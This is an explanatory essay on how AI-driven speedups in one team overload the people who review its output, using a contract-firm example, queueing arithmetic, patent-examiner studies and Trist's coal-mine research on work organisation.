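# How AI Speedups in One Part of an Organisation Put Pressure on Human Review in Others

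## How one team's speed becomes another team's workload

Organisations adopt AI unevenly. When a team gets a tool that writes code, drafts documents or picks out targets, it does that work much faster, while the teams around it keep the same staff and hours. These neighbouring teams, or adjacent functions, check, repair or use the faster team's output, or supply its inputs. Many run a checkpoint, a step where a person can examine a piece of work and stop it, change it or let it through. Researchers on work and safety have studied how new technology affects the jobs around it since the 1950s. The question matters more with AI because human control of AI systems often depends on a person reviewing their output.

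### A firm with two lawyers

Suppose a firm sells equipment to hospitals. Its contracts desk drafts 40 contracts a week, and two lawyers check them before they go to customers. The lawyers have 40 hours a week between them for this, and a careful reading takes 48 minutes, so they could read 50 contracts. Their capacity to read ten more is an example of slack, which is spare time, staff or stock that lets one part of an organisation absorb a change without passing it on.

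Then the desk gets an AI drafting tool and turns out 80 contracts a week. In the first week the lawyers use all their spare time and read 50, which leaves 30 waiting on Friday. By the end of the third week 90 are waiting, nearly two weeks' work, and salespeople have started to ring the lawyers directly. In the fourth week the lawyers read the payment and liability clauses properly and skim the rest. That takes half an hour a contract, which is just fast enough to stop the queue growing. In the fifth week the heads of sales and legal agree that, until the backlog clears, lawyers can sign small contracts on the standard template without reading them. An escaped error follows when one of these contracts takes effect with a customer's amendment that removes the cap on the firm's liability for late delivery.

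A lawyer at this firm still signs every contract, but some of these approvals are now nominal because the lawyer examines the contract too little to catch a mistake. Nobody intended to weaken legal review, and each step that led here was a response to a reasonable complaint.

### How closely the teams depend on each other

Researchers would call the firm a sociotechnical system, meaning that its tools and social arrangements depend on each other. Studies of British coal mines led to this idea and to the principle of designing the two together, since neither can be designed well alone. The firm bought a tool for one desk but did not change how that desk worked with the lawyers.

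How much a change in one team affects another depends on how their work is connected. In a 1967 book on organisations, the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence. In pooled interdependence, two teams contribute to the same organisation but pass no work between them, like the contracts desk and the staff canteen. In sequential interdependence, one team's output is the next team's input, as when drafts go to the lawyers. In reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth. Legal review is often reciprocal in practice, because a lawyer who sends a draft back will have to review it again. In an overloaded office, every draft sent back therefore adds to the lawyer's own backlog.

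Thompson's scheme is a rough way of sorting. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that it ranks the three ties without measuring how much more one team depends on another. Their example resembles the contract firm. A sales manager, whose rewards follow sales volume, needs a credit manager, who wants few bad debts, to approve an order. If the customer is reliable, both want the order to go ahead, so the dependence causes no trouble. If the customer is doubtful, each manager wants the other to do what the other least wants to do. The pressure on an approver therefore comes from the doubtful cases, which are the ones the approval exists for, and not from dependence alone.

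Speed matters as well as direction. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work on the subject began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, used the word "coupling" for how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one in which work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works and there is little slack. In a loosely coupled system, work can be delayed, and people can find substitutes or change the order of the steps. The contract firm is loosely coupled while a contract can wait a week, but much less so once the sales team has promised customers same-day signatures.

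Departments can become more tightly coupled when they lose spare capacity, even if nobody redesigns how they work. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe a large American hospital where an operation was ending but the recovery room was too full to take the patient. This was partly because a patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed. That bed was occupied by another patient, who was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to bring transport. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen add that running so full can be profitable because it spreads fixed costs over more patients, which helps explain why managers tolerate it.

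Perrow concluded from case studies of accidents that some systems are so complex and so tightly coupled that people should abandon them or redesign them completely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic, because engineers can loosen the coupling. Air traffic control does so by dividing the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers and by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An organisation can loosen the coupling around a checkpoint by allowing work to wait there. For example, a firm that tells customers to expect a contract in ten days gives its lawyers some protection against being rushed.

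### Why the saved time rarely stays saved

The contracts desk could have written its usual 40 contracts in half the week and spent the rest on training, or on checking its own drafts before they reached the lawyers. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex technology, explains why this seldom happens with his law of stretched systems, which he later developed with Erik Hollnagel. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states the law as "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". People use any improvement to work more intensely and at a faster pace. Thompson reasoned similarly in his 1967 book. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) includes his proposition that organisations with more capacity than their surroundings support will try to enlarge their domain, that is, find more to do.

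The evidence for the law is observational. Woods draws on field studies of technology change in settings such as cockpits, and quotes a review of the Gulf War which found that commanders took equipment meant to reduce fatigue and used it to get more, faster and more complicated work from its operators. The pattern is recurring and well described, but nobody in this work measured what share of a time saving disappears or how quickly. Such studies also can't support the claim that the law holds for "every system". It applies only when an organisation has unmet demand. If hospitals only ever wanted 40 contracts a week, a faster desk would have had no extra contracts to handle.

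Stretching means work intensification, in which people put more effort into each hour by working faster, doing more tasks at once or taking fewer pauses. In the contract firm, this affects the lawyers, who never received the tool.

### How a check wears away unnoticed

Stretching explains the extra work, but not why the lawyers read less thoroughly when they could have refused to hurry. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation as a point moving in a space with three edges: financial failure, a workload staff won't bear, and work that no longer does its job safely. Managers push away from the first edge by asking for efficiency, and workers push away from the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pushes send the point towards the third edge. It drifts that way because people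 vary how they work from day to day and tend to keep the variations that save money or trouble.

The drift is hard to see from inside because hazardous work usually has several layers of defence. When one layer fails, the others hold, so the people responsible get no warning. Whether a shortcut in one department is safe may also depend on shortcuts taken in others. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. Overloaded trucks, excess passengers, added equipment, time pressure from operations managers and a changed docking procedure all contributed. The people behind them worked in different places, and each was trying to keep costs down. Cook and Rasmussen add that an organisation's safety margin also shifts. After a long spell without accidents, people come to see a way of working they once considered risky as normal, and they can't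 know for certain where the limit of safe operation is until an accident happens.

Rasmussen took his evidence largely from accident investigations and court reports, including those on Bhopal and Chernobyl. These sources are rich but obviously biased, because they omit organisations that cut the same corners and came to no harm. In his entry, Perrow makes the same criticism of accident inquiries in general, saying that investigators find certain conditions at the plant that failed but do not visit plants where the same conditions did no damage. A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, turned Rasmussen's account into a working model and reproduced the drift. This shows that the account is internally consistent, but not how often or how far real organisations drift. Cook and Rasmussen noted in 2005 that there were few research results in the area.

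Overload can also make reviewers less attentive. Automation complacency is the habit of watching an automated system less closely than one should, usually because it is mostly right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the empirical studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention, which closely matches an overloaded reviewer's situation. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it.

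Evidence is more reassuring on a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should count against it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, and three more with experts on realistic tasks found only a weak effect. Thirteen studies are not many, but they suggest that a lawyer who will answer for a bad contract is a better reviewer than the laboratory results imply. They do not settle how careful that lawyer would be with twice as much to review.

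Even a perfectly attentive reviewer might check less as the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who sees some sign of how risky each AI draft is and decides whether to spend time examining it. In a longer queue, each minute of review holds up more drafts, so a draft has to look riskier before the reviewer examines it. If the drafts are also getting riskier, the reviewer checks less just when checking would help most. This is theory, not observation, but it matters for the remedy, because training that might help a complacent reviewer would do little for one who is making a sensible choice about limited time.

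### What the next step can do

An adjacent function facing more work than it has hours for has seven broad courses open to it.

| Response | In the contract firm | Effect on the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 30 more contracts wait each week | As careful as before, but later and later |
| Add reviewers | Legal finds 24 more lawyer-hours a week | Unchanged, at a cost |
| Review faster | Each contract gets 30 minutes, down from 48 | Probably shallower |
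| Review fewer items | The lawyers read 50 of the 80 | More than a third go out unread |
| Automate the review | Software approves standard contracts | Fewer pass before a person; the software's misses become the firm's |
| Limit the inflow | Legal accepts 50 contracts a week | Unchanged; the desk loses part of its gain |
| Use AI to make the check itself better | Software marks every departure from the template and a lawyer decides | May catch more in the same time |

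Most organisations will mix these responses, and the software companies, armies, exchanges and hospitals that have faced the problem differ in which they chose. The first is usually temporary, because a queue that grows every week eventually forces one of the others. Thompson expected organisations to turn to rationing once their buffers failed. According to Nickols, he also thought that overloaded people who can choose their tasks are tempted to pick those that improve their scores. For example, a legal team that has to report contracts cleared per week will clear the easy ones first.

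Software that marks where a contract departs from the standard terms improves a lawyer's review if the lawyer still reads the whole contract. If the lawyer reads only the marked passages, the software alone checks the rest, even if the procedure requires a lawyer to review all of it.

### Telling whether a check still works

Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy for drift was to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. For a human checkpoint, this means tracking a few things an outsider could count. Review coverage is the share of items a person examines. Review depth is how thoroughly the person examines them, as reflected in comments made and errors found. Time per item is easier to record than depth but also easier to misread, because a reviewer with a better tool or a better draft may need less time.

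The depth of review is also easy to misjudge. Suppose the lawyers used to send back eight contracts in 40 and now send back four in 80. The AI may write better contracts than the desk did, or the lawyers may have stopped reading closely, and the firm can't tell which from the return rate alone. It could find out by having someone slowly reread a random sample of approved contracts and count the errors the lawyers missed.

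The last thing to look for is whether a reviewer's refusal still stops the work, and what consequences the reviewer faces for refusing. In his entry, Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It expanded its trading staff and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors lacked the time to rate buildings properly, and the company encouraged them to accept properties that were too risky, because every policy brought in more premium to trade. Losses on those properties rose, but the trading profits more than covered them, so the company had no financial reason to give the inspectors their time back. Perrow does not name the firm or give figures, so the example is little more than an illustration.

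## What extra work does to a review step: the arithmetic

Speeding up one stage of a job shortens the whole job by less than people tend to expect, because the other stages take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which quantifies this effect, dates from 1967, when the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing runs were housekeeping that had to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not speed them up.

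Under the usual form of Amdahl's law, if a stage that takes a fraction P of the total time becomes S times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − P) + P/S) times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies this to chip design. If writing the design code takes a fifth of the total time and AI makes that part 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times as fast. With an infinitely fast tool, it would be 1.25 times as fast.

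Software development shows a similar gap. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive AI tools, ending with agents that work on their own, raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. A 2026 blog commentary of the same title fits these figures to Amdahl's law. On that fit, AI can speed up about 36% of the job, so even an infinitely fast coding tool would raise releases to only about one and a half times their old level. The fit is loose, because Amdahl's formula describes how long one job takes, while commits and releases are counts. The part AI does not speed up also includes planning and meetings, so these data do not isolate the delay from review.

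### Why queues make it worse

Amdahl's law adds up the time that people or machines spend working on a single job, but leaves out the time the job spends waiting behind other jobs. By this arithmetic, the worst a faster drafting tool can do is produce no gain. When drafts compete for the same reviewer, the result can be worse than no gain. Wang points out that an AI agent can produce more candidate designs than engineers and their testing tools can inspect, so that the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls.

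Gustafson's law (1988) is the standard optimistic reply to Amdahl's law. It assumes that people use a faster machine to solve bigger problems, instead of solving the same one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted work, where people could use agents to complete more routine tasks in the same time. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that organisations will do this. But Gustafson's calculation gives a favourable result only if the slow, sequential part stays the same size as the work grows. Review usually grows with the work, because someone has to read every extra draft.

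In this illustrative queue, a reviewer works an eight-hour day and spends an average of 48 minutes on each item, giving a capacity of ten items a day. Items arrive at random moments, and review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Under these assumptions, the mean time from an item's arrival to the reviewer's decision is 1/(daily capacity − daily arrivals) days.

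| Arrivals a day | Utilisation (arrivals divided by capacity) | Mean time from arrival to decision | Items waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | A third of a day | 2.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 14 | 140% | Keeps rising | Grows by 4 a day |

Going from 7 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 36% to the work and makes the delay six times as long, even though the reviewer still has enough hours for everything. This happens because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. If nothing arrives on Tuesday morning, those hours are lost, and when six items arrive together that afternoon, the reviewer can clear them only with the capacity left over from the normal flow, which at 9.5 arrivals a day is half an item a day. A review team can therefore face long delays well before its workload exceeds its hours. At 14 arrivals a day it never catches up,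 and after 20 working days about 80 items are waiting, which is eight days' work.

### Halving the time per item

Suppose a faster drafting team doubles the inflow from 7 items a day to 14, and the reviewer responds by spending 24 minutes on each instead of 48. Capacity rises to 20 items a day and utilisation returns to 70%. The mean time to a decision falls to a sixth of a day, half what it was before the drafting team sped up.

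Extra work leads to more missed errors. Suppose the share of items that still contain an error after r hours of review is p(r) = 0.02 + 0.18e^(−2r). Without review, 20% of items have an error. Review removes errors quickly at first and then more slowly, and 2% of items have an error that no amount of reading would find. At 0.8 hours per item, the reviewer misses an error in 5.6% of items, so 7 items a day produce about 0.39 escaped errors. At 0.4 hours, the share is 10.1%, and 14 items a day produce about 1.41. Doubling the number of items therefore multiplies the number of escaped errors by 3.6.

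The only measure that has got worse is the number of errors that escape review, and those errors tend to surface later and in another department. A manager could therefore easily take the change for an improvement. Decisions come back faster, and the reviewer catches more errors each day, about 1.39 compared with 1.01, because there are more errors to catch.

Skimming every item is still better than checking seven fully and leaving the other seven unread, which would take the same 5.6 hours of reading a day but let about 1.79 errors a day escape. If all the items look equally risky, it is better to give each a little time, since reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes. With a second reviewer, each item could get the full 48 minutes, and escaped errors would rise only in proportion to the extra work, to 0.79 a day.

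How much accuracy a reviewer loses by hurrying depends on the material. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on how fast radiologists should read scans of the colon, notes that quick reading may do little harm with a simple X-ray but is commonly harmful with a scan that has many images. Similarly, hurrying probably does less harm when reviewing a standard order form than a 60-page contract.

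Patent examination provides better evidence, because there an employer did cut review time by about half. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade reduces an examiner's allotted hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through these promotions. Examiners are promoted after different numbers of years, so the study could separate the effect of having less time from the effect of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners were not just getting easier cases.

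With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare. As the allotted time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Inventors who received US patents from these busier examiners were less likely to win patents in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. This suggests that some of the extra patents were bad, although it doesn't count mistakes directly.

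The errors leaned towards approval because US law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they find a ground for refusal, and because a grant takes less writing than a refusal. Many workplace checks also make approval easier than refusal. A lawyer, for example, has to give reasons for returning a contract but not for signing it.

### What a reviewer would choose

In the example above, the reviewer halved the time spent on every item. *Queue & AI*, by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo, works out how a reviewer should divide limited time between drafts of different risk. Its model has one team with a fixed amount of attention. The team can do a task by hand, or it can have an AI produce a draft without using any human time and then spend r hours checking it. If the team misses an error, the task may come back and need repair. The average human time per AI task is therefore r + p(r) ×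 μ, where p(r) is the chance of a miss and μ is the average repair time.

Their starting point is a standard result of queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

Mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean time per task

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² measures how uneven the task times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the queue of 48-minute reviews, c² equals 1, so the middle term is also 1. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the formula gives a wait of 19 × 0.1, or 1.9 days, and the review itself takes another 0.1 days, for a total of 2 days.

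Because of the middle term, AI can lengthen a queue even when it saves time on average. One very long task delays everything behind it, so a team whose task times vary widely has longer waits than a team with the same average and less variation. Bartolucci and Vivo call the resulting gap the variance wedge. In their example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to check, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and the repair takes another 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

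Below about 0.76 arrivals an hour, the AI-assisted team has longer waits. At an average of 0.5 arrivals an hour, the formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. Above 0.76, the time saving outweighs the unevenness, so the AI-assisted team has shorter waits. At 0.9 arrivals an hour, the wait is about 3.1 hours with AI and nearly 5 without.

The wedge in this example is smaller than it sounds because it covers only the time before someone starts on a task. When the work itself is included, the nine minutes that AI saves largely make up for the longer wait. The AI route is then slower only between about 0.48 and 0.67 arrivals an hour, and by little more than a minute. A wedge could be much larger where repairs are rarer and longer, but it is mainly a problem for teams with time to spare. For an overloaded reviewer, the part of the model that covers what gets checked matters more.

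### Checking less without any bias

Suppose the reviewer glances at a draft and puts the chance of an error at π. An escaped error would cost K. Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, which stands for the reviewer's skill at checking. Each hour of review also has a price, θ, which is the cost of making everything else in the queue wait. The reviewer picks the review time r that minimises the total cost:

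θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Review initially reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ an hour. If that rate is below θ, review isn't worth starting, so the reviewer passes any draft whose risk π is below θ/(κK) without examining it. Above that threshold, the best review time is (1/κ) × log(κKπ/θ), which increases with the draft's risk and decreases as θ rises.

θ rises with the length of the queue, and the threshold rises with it. Review time then feeds back into the queue in two ways. Checking takes up hours, but skipped checks let errors through that return as repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ at which the reviewer's choices produce the very congestion they respond to. There can be more than one such value, and they report the least congested. The same team could in principle settle into a worse state, with longer waits and less checking.

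The paper compares two workloads with the same number of drafts, one with a larger share of risky drafts. The threshold for review is a 10.6% risk of error with the ordinary mix and 32.9% with the riskier mix. A draft with a 25% risk would therefore get about 26 minutes of review under the ordinary mix and none under the riskier one. Utilisation rises only from about 50% to 62%, so in this example drafts like that one go unreviewed while the team still has more than a third of its time free.

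This result does not depend on automation complacency or any other bias. The reviewer in the model judges every risk correctly, never gets tired and counts all the harm from an escaped error. With the staff available, skipping those drafts minimises total losses. If the outcome is unacceptable, the problem is how much reviewing time the organisation provides or which losses it counts.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) studies services such as medical diagnosis, where another test improves accuracy but keeps others waiting. It finds that, under certain conditions, a longer queue narrows the range of doubt in which another test is worthwhile. Reviewers can also check too little when there is no queue. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers acting rationally in their own interest hand too much to AI, and the institution's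 quality falls unless they verify the output reliably enough.

People do not follow the rule closely. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test of a related model in which participants stopped testing too early when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. They responded to congestion, but not strongly enough. An overloaded reviewer may therefore check more carefully than is optimal in the model and let the queue grow. It is unclear how long that would last in a workplace, where salespeople may press reviewers for decisions in a way that laboratory participants don't experience.

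### When AI relieves an overloaded queue

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up with its work if it saves enough of the team's own time. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's condition, checking and expected repairs must together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and the team must use AI for enough of its tasks. The condition doesn't depend on how quickly the AI writes a draft.

With their figures of 1 hour per task by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, a team with 10% more work than it has hours for must use AI on at least 61% of tasks to stop its queue growing. If the excess is more than about 18%, using AI on every task won't be enough. If a fully occupied team's inflow doubles, it would need to cut the human time per task by more than half, including time spent on repairs.

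The same test applies to the reviewer who now gets 14 items a day. Eight hours shared among 14 items is 34 minutes each, so a 24-minute review leaves about 10 minutes to spare per item. But one item in ten now has an error that the reviewer misses. If those errors come back to the same reviewer and take more than about an hour and three-quarters each to fix, the queue starts growing again despite the skimming.

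The reviewer's figures look fine if someone else has to deal with the errors. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI route will seem cheaper than it is when customers, auditors or other teams do the repairs, because the organisation has only moved the work. In the contract firm, the finance department might get the bill for a missing liability cap two years later.

### Which assumptions matter

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and have no field data. Others have begun to measure real review loads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), for example, studies one company's developers over 28 months. Bartolucci and Vivo's model also takes the number of arriving tasks as an input, so it doesn't predict that a faster drafting team will send more work. Anyone applying the model to that case has to enter the increase themselves.

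Treating the reviewers as a single team with one pool of hours is a fairly harmless simplification. Having several reviewers share a queue shortens waits, but they still can't work more hours than they have. Bartolucci and Vivo think the real limit is often a few senior people, so AI could relieve the junior staff and overload the seniors. They also assume that tasks arrive independently. Real work tends to come in bursts, such as before deadlines, which makes waits longer.

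The assumption of fixed error rates matters much more. Escaped errors depend on both volume and the share of items with a missed error, so better drafts can offset higher volume, but only if the improvement is large. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate. Each decision is more reliable, but harmful approvals still rise by half. For the reviewer who went from 7 items to 14 and halved the time on each, the share of drafts with an error would have to fall from 20% to about 5.6% to keep the number of escaped errors the same. This assumes that the shorter review catches the same proportion of errors in the better drafts as in the current ones.

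An AI tool could well improve by that much, and a reviewer would then be right to check less. The calculation's assumption about review is weaker. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so as drafts get better, people may catch a smaller proportion of the errors that remain.

The model also has no AI reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that this omission changes little, because if a person remains accountable, someone with limited time must ultimately verify the AI's checks too. That is true, but it doesn't determine how much time that person needs. Someone who audits one decision in twenty needs far fewer hours than someone who reads them all. Software that helps a person find errors faster would also raise κ and so lower the threshold for checking. The effect of adding an AI reviewer therefore depends largely on how good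 it is and whether it misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. Wang warns that AI agents may share training data or a mistaken specification, in which case running several of them adds less confidence than it seems to.

If neither better drafts nor better checking tools close the gap, organisations could slow down and wait for their reviewers, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects them not to. It argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while expert verification gets more expensive, which gives firms a reason to use unverified AI output. This argument is also theoretical, and its force depends on who pays when something goes wrong.

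Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold allows for that, since θ and K partly reflect an organisation's own decisions. Telling customers to expect a contract in ten days, for example, lowers θ, so more drafts are worth checking. If customers bear most of the losses from a bad contract, a firm that counts only its own losses will use too low a value of K and check too little. Making the firm liable for those losses would correct this. But neither change gives reviewers more time, and a reviewer with 14 items and eight hours can still spend only about 34 minutes on each, on average.

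## British coal mines: one technology, two ways of organising work

Coal was Britain's main source of power after the Second World War, and the newly nationalised mines were struggling to produce enough of it. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity had not kept up with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, looked for the cause in what mechanisation had done to the miners' work groups. Their paper, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951), is the starting point of sociotechnical theory.

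### From small groups to three shifts

Before mechanisation, a small group of miners worked its own short stretch of coal with little supervision. The same men cut the coal, loaded it and propped up the roof. Bad cutting made loading harder, but the delay stayed within the group. Trist and Bamforth called this responsible autonomy, meaning that the group decides how to divide and pace the work and answers for the whole result.

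Conveyor belts then made it practical to work a single coal face 80 or more yards long, which miners called a longwall. The work became a daily cycle spread over three shifts. On one shift, men used electrical machines to cut a slot under the coal, then drilled and blasted it loose. On the next, fillers shovelled it on to the conveyor and set roof supports as they cleared the face. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward, while stonemen extended the tunnels. Cutting could not start again until this was done. The steps had a fixed order and the pit raised coal to the surface only at set times, so the shifts were tightly coupled.

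Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, describe how problems passed from group to group around such a cycle. Their account is a revision of two chapters of *Organizational Choice*, the 1963 book on the institute's later studies in the Durham coalfield. On the conventional longwall they studied, 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay sheet. The cuttermen were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and took little care to keep their roof supports out of the pullers' way. The pullers left old supports lying where the cutting machine had to pass.

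Much of the trouble fell on the filling shift. Fillers had to deal with whatever the cutting shift had done badly, and they also needed a working conveyor and a supply of empty tubs, neither of which they controlled. A later chapter about this shift is titled *The Stress of Isolated Dependence*. On the conventional face, 69% of cycles were behind schedule when the filling shift ended, and none were ahead.

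The fillers passed some of this on to the pullers. On average they left 11% of the coal on the face, and the pullers had to clear it before starting their own work. Trist and colleagues found that extra work outside their proper tasks took up 62% of the pullers' time and 37% of the fillers'. The fillers' figure probably understates their burden, because a badly cut face also makes ordinary shovelling harder.

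Extra work took up 32% of the whole team's time. Only 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another.

### Why nobody stopped it

Management paid for the extra work, so the men who received it had little reason to object, which left those who caused it with no reason to change. Trist and colleagues call this arrangement "made work" and describe it as largely unwitting collusion. Each group was trying to get more out of the same budget, and passing on paid work let them do so without competing openly, which would have damaged the solidarity they needed against management.

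The men also protected themselves by sharing earnings and looking after each other within their task group, while treating other groups with suspicion. A group that met bad conditions could not swap with another, so the easiest relief was to stay at home.

Supervisors had to coordinate the cycle from outside the work groups. The deputies, the first-line supervisors, spent much of their time dealing with breakdowns and arguing over what each group should do and what it would cost. The price list for this one face had 170 items. The officials above the deputies took men off night-shift repairs to help faces that had fallen behind. This left the haulage system, which carried coal away from the faces, in poor condition and caused more delays.

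Managers had stopped noticing the problem. The undermanager and the colliery manager had recommended the seam to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation. When the researchers presented their results, managers at first explained them away as a special case.

### The same work under one team

Miners had already found an alternative in a South Yorkshire pit where Bamforth used to work. Men on a new seam there had proposed going back to self-managing groups, this time with modern equipment. The researchers later found Durham miners doing the same on full longwalls, which many in the industry had thought impossible. People there called it composite working.

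The composite face that Trist and colleagues studied was in the same seam as the conventional one, at a neighbouring pit. Its 41 men did the same jobs with the same cutting technology, but they worked as one team and shared their pay equally. They planned their own rotation between tasks and shifts. Men who finished their shift's work early started the next task, which on the conventional face would have been someone else's job. Creating extra work for a later shift no longer paid, because the basic wage covered any extra work and 42% of possible earnings depended on output.

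| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on extra work | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after filling | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the team first missed a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

Part of the difference in tonnage came from the composite face's thicker coal and better haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated how much each face could have produced in its own conditions, arriving at 4.5 tons for the conventional face and 5.6 for the composite one. The 78% figure fully allows for the conventional face's poor haulage, and would be 67% without that allowance. The researchers thought the full allowance was generous, since the haulage was poor partly because its repair men were always away helping faces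 that were running late.

Absence was lower on the composite face for every recorded reason. Men there missed 3.2% of shifts through accidents, compared with 6.8% on the conventional face, and 0.4% without giving a reason, compared with 4.3%. Some of this gap may come from differences between the two pits, since face workers across the composite team's whole pit were absent 12% of the time, compared with 20% for the conventional team.

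Supervisors' work also changed. On the composite face there were seven pay items to settle, and deputies had more time for safety and for supplying the face before the men ran short. One of the three officials above them was no longer needed. The colliery manager told the researchers, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit."

### Sharing a delay between shifts

A further comparison involved two composite teams on adjacent faces in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. The men in one team mostly kept to their own jobs, while those in the other rotated freely. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal.

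The two teams differed more when the work got harder. In the last five months the seam deteriorated, so each cut produced more material to move and the men had less time at the face. One-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but did not rise significantly in the rotating team. When a shift in the fixed-job team inherited a delay, it tried to clear all of it before going home. The rotating team spread the recovery over two or three shifts, because its men had worked on all of them and knew what each could manage. It also kept its most experienced men on the most critical tasks.

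Rotation had limits. Both teams began to miss cuts in this period, by which time each filler was handling 17.5 tons a shift.

### The design principles

Joint optimisation is sociotechnical theory's principle of designing tools and work organisation together to get the best combined result. Engineers had usually chosen the machinery first and then fitted jobs to it, expecting better pay or friendlier management to make up for any harm to the workers. Dividing the men by task on the conventional longwall looked efficient for each task, but it left nobody at the face responsible for the whole cycle.

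A related rule is that people should control a problem as close as possible to where it arises. If a cutting machine leaves coal behind, the cutters can deal with it more easily than the fillers can, and far more easily than an official who hears about it the next day. The people at the source need the skills and authority to fix the problem, and a reason to do so. The conventional cuttermen had the skills, but their pay gave them a reason to keep moving rather than stop to fix problems.

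### How strong the evidence is

The main comparison covers one conventional face and one composite face. Trist and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the best conventional faces probably outperformed the weakest composite ones. They claim to have established the direction of the effect, but not its size. Trist was less careful in his 1981 history, which puts composite output 25% higher than on a face "similar in every respect" except work organisation, although the original study had to adjust for differences in the coal and the haulage.

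The researchers also favoured composite working. Trist writes that, before the Durham work, he already believed small self-regulating groups held the key to much that could be improved at work. However, both faces were ordinary production faces and the miners had designed composite working themselves, so the researchers had not set up an experiment to favour it. Cycle records and absence figures are also less open to biased interpretation than interviews. But the composite men had chosen their own teammates and had qualified for several jobs, and such a team might have done well under other arrangements too.

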